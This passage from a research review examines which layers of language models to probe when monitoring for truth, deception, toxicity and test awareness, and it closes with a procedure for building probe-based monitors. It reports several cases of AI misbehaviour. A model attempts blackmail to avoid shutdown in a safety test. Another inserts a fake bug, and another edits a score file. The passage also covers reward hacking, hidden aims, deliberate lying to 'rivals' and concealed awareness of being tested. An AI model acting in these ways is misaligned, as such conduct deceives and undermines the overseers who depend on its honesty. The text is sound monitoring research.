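The evidence that models are most alike in their middle layers is even weaker. Like Huh and colleagues, both Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues kept only the best-matching pair of layers, so their results don't show where the similarity is. In Zhou and colleagues' models, CKA was nearly constant from layer to layer, and the gap between translated and shuffled sentences was about as large at the end as in the middle. Usama and Chang found a score of 0.000 at the embeddings and 0.944 in the middle, but the zero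 may be due to the prompts. If all prompts end with the same token, the embedding at that position is identical for every problem, and CKA has no variation to compare.

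## At which depth to look for truth, deception and other safety-relevant concepts

Since the evidence for a shared middle is weak, a layer that works for monitoring one model is only a first guess for another. Even within a single model, a concept may not have one best layer. For truth, the best-studied case, the best depth for reading it depends on how researchers train their probes and on how much work the model has to do to find the true answer.

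### True and false statements

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, read activations from layer 12 of the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. Their classifier told the two apart with 94% accuracy. Even at a well-chosen layer, truth probes trained on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, write Bürger and colleagues' model of an activation as

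h = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a truth direction that reverses for negated statements.

Suppose μ is zero, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). True affirmative statements are then at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2), so a probe trained on them would use w = (1, 2). A true negated statement is at (1, −2) and scores 1 − 4 = −3, while a false one is at (−1, 2) and scores 3. The probe therefore gets every negated statement wrong, although (1, 0) would classify all four kinds of statement correctly. The remedy is to add negated statements to the training data, though a researcher who saw this failure might try another layer instead.

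Long and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to judge statements after an honest, neutral or deceptive instruction. Llama judged simple affirmative statements correctly 97% of the time under the honest instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. They trained a probe for each layer and instruction to predict the answer the model was supposed to give. Probe accuracy peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma, at relative depths of 0.44 and 0.50.

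The peak layer depended somewhat on the test. When Long and colleagues applied the probes to statements joined by "and" or "or" and to less uniform factual claims, Llama's peak moved to layer 16. In Gemma, ordinary logistic regression gave an uneven curve on these statements, while the curve for a probe based on t_G levelled off at layer 21.

They also compared the average sparse autoencoder features under different instructions. For statements about cities, the difference between the features under honest and deceptive instructions grew most sharply around layers 10 to 15 of Llama. Honest and neutral instructions produced a much smaller difference even though their wording also differs, so wording alone is an unlikely explanation. The features could still reflect the task of giving wrong answers, which the model might do without representing it as deception.

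Long and colleagues suggest that the middle layers preserve the facts and that later layers change which answer the model gives. Their probes can't establish this, because the deceptive instruction always calls for the opposite of the true answer. A newly trained probe can therefore succeed whether the layer represents the truth or the planned lie.

### What is true and what the model will say

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this ambiguity with a simple game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and give rivals the opposite answer.

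| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so training a probe to predict one is the same as training it to predict the other. With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of a for the truth has an AUROC of 1 − a for the prescribed answer.

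Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels perfect aliasing. It matters for monitoring because a truth probe trained on honest behaviour may score far below 0.5 when the model lies. A probe that follows the prescribed answer would also score this low, so the score alone does not show that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

Training on both kinds of user fixes this, because the labels then differ. Jayabahu also assigned the answers 0 and 1 to new letters on every trial, so the probes could not succeed by reading the output letter. The table gives AUROC for the true bit at the last layer, on trials with rivals that the probes had not seen.

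| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, instructed to deceive rivals | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, different training settings | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

The probe did not invert for the model in the last row, which had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Its answers to rivals were therefore wrong about half the time, but it did not systematically deceive them.

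Depth made a large difference for the probes trained only on allies. In the models with inverted probes that Jayabahu examined layer by layer, these probes identified the truth perfectly at some earlier layer and inverted only later. In the rewarded Llama model, AUROC was 0.000 at layers 18 to 21 of 32, so a monitor just past the midpoint would have labelled the lie as true. Jayabahu notes that Mallen and colleagues (2024) also found that probes on middle layers usually track a model's knowledge rather than its output.

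These results favour reading truth before the model settles on its answer, but they don't identify one layer for truth. In Gemma, probes trained on both kinds of user were already perfect by layer 4, perhaps because the prompt gave the bit directly and the model only had to copy it. Jayabahu therefore designed a second task in which the model had to infer the bit. For example, one queue holds 74 items and another holds 21, and the bit is 1 if the first queue has fewer.

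The answer depends on both which queue is longer and whether the rule says "fewer" or "more", just as the sentiment of "not bad" depends on both words together. In Gemma, probes stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached an AUROC of 1.000 by about layer 24, at a relative depth of 0.57. In Qwen 2.5 14B, they reached 1.000 from layer 32 of 48, or 0.67. The depth at which probes can read truth therefore depends on the steps needed to work it out.

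Training on both users roughly doubled the number of examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. This training also requires labelled lies, which developers may not have for a model whose deception nobody has discovered. In the rewarded Gemma model, adding the direction that best predicted the truth to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the layers and strengths tested.

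Retraining a probe can mislead. Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B with 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. New probes for each version, trained on allies, had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rivals. A single probe trained on another version and left unchanged scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all of them. For one version, both probes were perfect on allies, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one scored 0.986. Much of the apparent difference between instructions therefore came from the probes. A layer scan also trains a new probe at every layer, so a sudden drop in its curve can come from the probes too.

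However, retraining a probe can work better than reusing it unchanged. When Jayabahu applied a probe trained on the task with a stated bit to the task with an inferred one, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while retrained probes were perfect by layer 24.

### Truth, toxicity and sentiment compared

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, compared several concepts within the same models. They trained a probe for each concept at every layer and recorded its average score, w · h, on texts that have the concept. They found the layer where this score rose most from the previous layer, which they call the belief point.

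| Concept | Gemma 2 2B, 26 layers | Relative depth | Llama 3.2 1B, 16 layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 14 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Toxicity | 22 | 0.85 | 14 | 0.88 |

In Gemma, the sentiment score also rose late. The reasoning score, which contrasted multi-step questions with simple recall, fell below its starting value between layers 6 and 14 and recovered at layer 15. Toxicity appeared at about the same relative depth in both models, but truthfulness did not, so a monitor designer could not have used Gemma's truthfulness layer to predict Llama's.

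The steepest rise also may not show where a concept forms. The score grows when activation vectors get longer, and it is computed only on texts that contain the concept, so it could rise even if the separation from other texts stayed the same. For toxicity, Palit and colleagues found that two features in Gemma's first layer, which respond to insults and slurs, already carried most of the signal that predicts the probe's score. Much of the information was therefore available long before layer 22. Jin and colleagues' probes likewise detected sentiment early in Gemma 7B, although sentiment has a late belief point in the smaller Gemma model.

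To test their account, Palit and colleagues traced which features contributed to the probe's toxicity score and which contributed to the next token, then removed the features that mattered for only one of them. In Gemma, removing the features that mattered only for the toxicity score reduced it from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those that mattered only for the next token changed it every time but hardly affected the toxicity score.

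A model can therefore detect toxic content while producing a harmless continuation, which is useful for monitoring. The evidence was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the truthfulness features reduced Gemma's score only from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed a quarter of the next tokens. In Llama, removing them at layer 1 had almost no effect on the score. The result pointing to layer 1 may therefore be an artefact of the measure rather than evidence that Llama computes there whether a statement is true.

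### What the Jacobian lens showed in audits

The probes described so far look for a concept chosen in advance. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can get candidate concepts from the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which translates activations into tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the lens to Anthropic's own safety tests, using the middle band of layers where the readings are meaningful.

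In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. While the model read the emails about the affair, the readings included "leverage", "scandal" and the first part of "blackmail". While it read the shutdown announcement, they included "threat", "survival" and "preservation". Just before the model began its response, they included "leverage" and "threatening".

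"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt, which suggests that the model recognised the situation as artificial. To see whether this recognition affected its behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens directions of 28 tokens, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", from the whole band at every token position. They ran each of six versions of the test 30 times.

| | Directions intact | Directions removed |
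|---|---|---|
| Model states that it is being tested | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

This is good evidence that recognising the test was one reason the model behaved well. It was not the only reason, since the model still declined to blackmail in 93% of the runs after the removal. The table also shows why finding a concept in a reading does not establish that the model will act on it. Anyone reading these emails might think of leverage, and an alarm triggered by that word would have been false in the intact runs, none of which ended in attempted blackmail.

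In other audits, the readings matched what the model did. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared at the comma where it changed its plan, and "fake" appeared at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another, Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. The readings included "manipulation" as it typed the false values. These cases were selected, so they show that the lens can reveal such behaviour but not how often it would.

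Gurnee and colleagues also tested two models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, each with a comparison model. The first had learned to cheat on programming tasks. At the start of its answers to 40 ordinary programming requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" often appeared among the top ten readings across the band, while the comparison model showed almost none. The words appeared even when the model had only read documents about cheating and had not yet been rewarded for it. They became more frequent after reward training and less frequent after safety training. On requests that did not involve programming, the lens gave no signal at any stage.

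The second model had a hidden aim of exploiting biases in the reward models that developers use to score answers during training. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 readings even for unrelated questions, such as a multiplication problem, and never appeared in the comparison model. The logit lens did not show either word at the same positions. The counts are summed over the whole band, so they don't identify the best layer, but they show that the choice of instrument can matter as much as the choice of depth.

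Gurnee and colleagues warn that misbehaviour a model has practised enough may not appear in the J-lens. Their own experiments support this concern. For instance, a model can use the length of a line to decide where to break it without any word for the length appearing in the readings. The lens could also miss plans that cannot be expressed as a single token. An absence of alarming words in the readings is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

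### What natural language autoencoders read

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in sentences, which removes the restriction to single tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the language model under study. The first copy receives an activation h and writes a short text z about it. The second receives only the text and produces an estimate ĥ(z) of the original activation. Training reduces the average of

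‖h − ĥ(z)‖².

The second copy can reconstruct the activation only if the text carries information about it. In the evaluated versions, the second copy recovered 60 to 80% of the activations' variance from the texts.

Each autoencoder reads a single layer, which in most of the experiments was two thirds of the way through the model. The choice of layer affected the descriptions of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden aim of pleasing reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read a layer just before this model's midpoint, because earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias there. The descriptions from that layer named reward-model bias, and some named the fictional study that had taught the model about it. Autoencoders at two thirds of the depth often described particular biases, such as a preference for certain ingredients in recipes, but did not mention reward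 models.

Perhaps the model represents the general aim first and the particular behaviour later. An auditor who read only the later layer would have seen the individual behaviours but missed their common cause.

Depth also affected the result of an intervention on poetry. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, descriptions of its activations suggested that it had planned to end on "rabbit" before starting the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to refer to a mouse, converted it back into an activation and replaced the original with it. When they did this in Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the plan, the model consistently ended on "mouse". The same replacement did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, where they read activations two thirds of the way through the model. The models differ, so depth may not be the only explanation.

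The descriptions can also reveal that a model suspects it is being tested when it doesn't say so. In Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response if any description mentioned an evaluation. More than 5% of responses met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never stated the suspicion. Two of 50 ordinary programming sessions also met it, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

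Adding vectors for test awareness at every layer raised the measured awareness, and subtracting them lowered it. More realistic prompts also tended to lower it. These results make it likely that the measure tracks something real, but they don't show that a reading of 20% means the model was suspicious 20% of the time. In the blackmail test, the descriptions mentioned the evaluation less often than the model itself did. The 50 tokens usually did not include the short passage where the model stated its suspicion, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention it. A monitor at the right depth can therefore still fail if it reads the wrong tokens.

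The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean history, one named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true. The first copy is also a full language model and might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Since each description takes about 500 tokens to write, the method is better suited to suggesting hypotheses about selected passages than to continuous monitoring.

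### One layer or several

Researchers choose layers for different reasons. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy. They chose the layer where adding the vector changed the model's behaviour most.

| Source | What it looks for | Layers | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bürger and colleagues | Truth | 12 of 32 | True and false statements are furthest apart |
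| Palit and colleagues | Truth, toxicity, sentiment, reasoning | One for each concept | Steepest rise in the probe's score |
| Chen and colleagues | Character traits | A single layer | Strongest effect of steering |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Plans and test awareness | 38 to 92% of the depth | Meaningful readings |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | A hidden aim | Just before the midpoint | Earlier research found a related feature there |

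These criteria can disagree even for the same concept and model, as the study of reading and steering emotion showed. The criterion that matters for a monitor is reliable detection.

The evidence broadly favours middle layers for detecting deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate deceptive from honest arguments written by Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy was near chance in early layers, highest in the middle and slightly lower towards the end. The best probes exceeded 90% accuracy, but those on the smallest models stayed at chance, so choosing the right depth doesn't help if the model has no signal that a probe can read.

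Boxo and colleagues also removed one direction after another and kept finding new ones that separated the two kinds of argument. They found about 20 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. Reading one direction at one layer therefore captures only part of the information that separates them. Some of these directions may reflect style or topic, though, and using more of them does not necessarily improve detection of new lies.

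A probe's training examples may matter more than the choice of layer. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared about 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in their performance, far more than the choice of layer did. These prompts tell the model to be honest or deceptive, and the probe is trained to distinguish the two cases. Jayabahu found that such probes can do this even on text that makes no claim, so they may detect the instruction to lie without detecting whether the model is lying.

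Reading several layers can still help because concepts form at different depths, as the general aim and the particular biases do in Haiku 3.5. It can also reveal disagreement between layers. If a probe in the middle of the network outputs 1 and another near the end outputs 0, the model may be about to say something other than what it represents as true. Averaging the two scores would hide this disagreement.

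Probing neighbouring layers adds little, because they contain much of the same information. Palit and colleagues found that in Gemma, starting around layers 8 to 12, the sets of features contributing to a probe's score overlapped by about 90% between adjacent layers. A few widely spaced layers should therefore be more informative than a block of adjacent ones.

Reading more layers also gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a monitor reads 32 layers, and each one wrongly triggers an alarm on 1% of harmless texts. If the errors were independent and one alarm were enough to flag a text, the monitor would flag 1 − 0.99³², or about 28%, of harmless texts. The errors of real layers overlap, so the rate would be lower, but the designer still has to set the threshold for the combined monitor rather than for each layer.

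### How luck can pick a layer

Searching for the best layer also inflates its score. Suppose a researcher tests one probe at each of 80 layers on 100 examples, half of them deceptive, and none of the probes has learned anything useful. Each has an expected accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. If the layers' results were independent, the highest of the 80 would be about 2.4 standard deviations above the average, at 50 + 2.4 × 5 = 62%. In about nine out of ten such searches, at least one useless probe would reach 60%.

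Neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes, so the problem is smaller. If the 80 layers behaved like 10 independent ones, the best would score about 58%. More examples help too. With 1,000 examples instead of 100, the best of 80 independent layers would score about 54%.

Chance can also determine which of several good probes scores highest. If probes at 20 layers all had a true accuracy of 90%, and their errors on 100 examples were independent, the best would score about 95%. Any of the 20 could come first, so the best probe's layer would not be evidence of where the model represents deception. On new examples, that probe would score 90% on average.

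The same error can affect any choice made after seeing the results. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, a single probe chosen for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each kind afterwards raised it by 0.108, but part of that gain may be luck. Tests on synthetic examples, where the kind of deception was known in advance, suggest at least some of the improvement is real.

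### A procedure for choosing a layer

These results support the following procedure for a monitor that uses probes.

1. **Scan every layer.** Train the probes on examples in which the concept differs from whatever might stand in for it. For truth, this means negated as well as affirmative statements, and cases where the model lies as well as cases where it is honest. Include a baseline that sees only the words and a control task with random labels. Try several token positions, because the best layer may depend on them.

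2. **Choose on separate data.** With 1,000 labelled examples, one could train on 600, choose the layer on 200 and keep 200 for a final test. If several neighbouring layers do equally well, one in the middle of that range is a safer choice than an isolated peak. Repeating the whole scan with shuffled labels shows how high the best layer would score by luck.

3. **Test once on new contexts.** Keep the probe and its threshold fixed, and use topics, prompts and kinds of deception that did not appear in the earlier steps. With 200 test examples and a true accuracy of 90%, the result still has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The rate of false alarms on ordinary use matters as much as accuracy, because most of what a monitor reads will be harmless.

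4. **Check causally.** Remove or add the direction, with random directions for comparison. A probe that fails this check may still be a useful detector, as in Jayabahu's game, but it needs more frequent testing on new kinds of input.

5. **Rescan for each model.** The same relative depth in a related model is a reasonable place to start, but Palit and colleagues' results for truthfulness show how far off it can be. Further training of the same model also calls for a new scan. Jayabahu cites a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which deception probes fell to an average AUROC of 0.376 on unfamiliar material after reinforcement learning, even though the training had never targeted the probes. The new scan should include the old probe, unchanged, alongside the retrained ones, since their disagreement can show whether the model or only the probe has changed.
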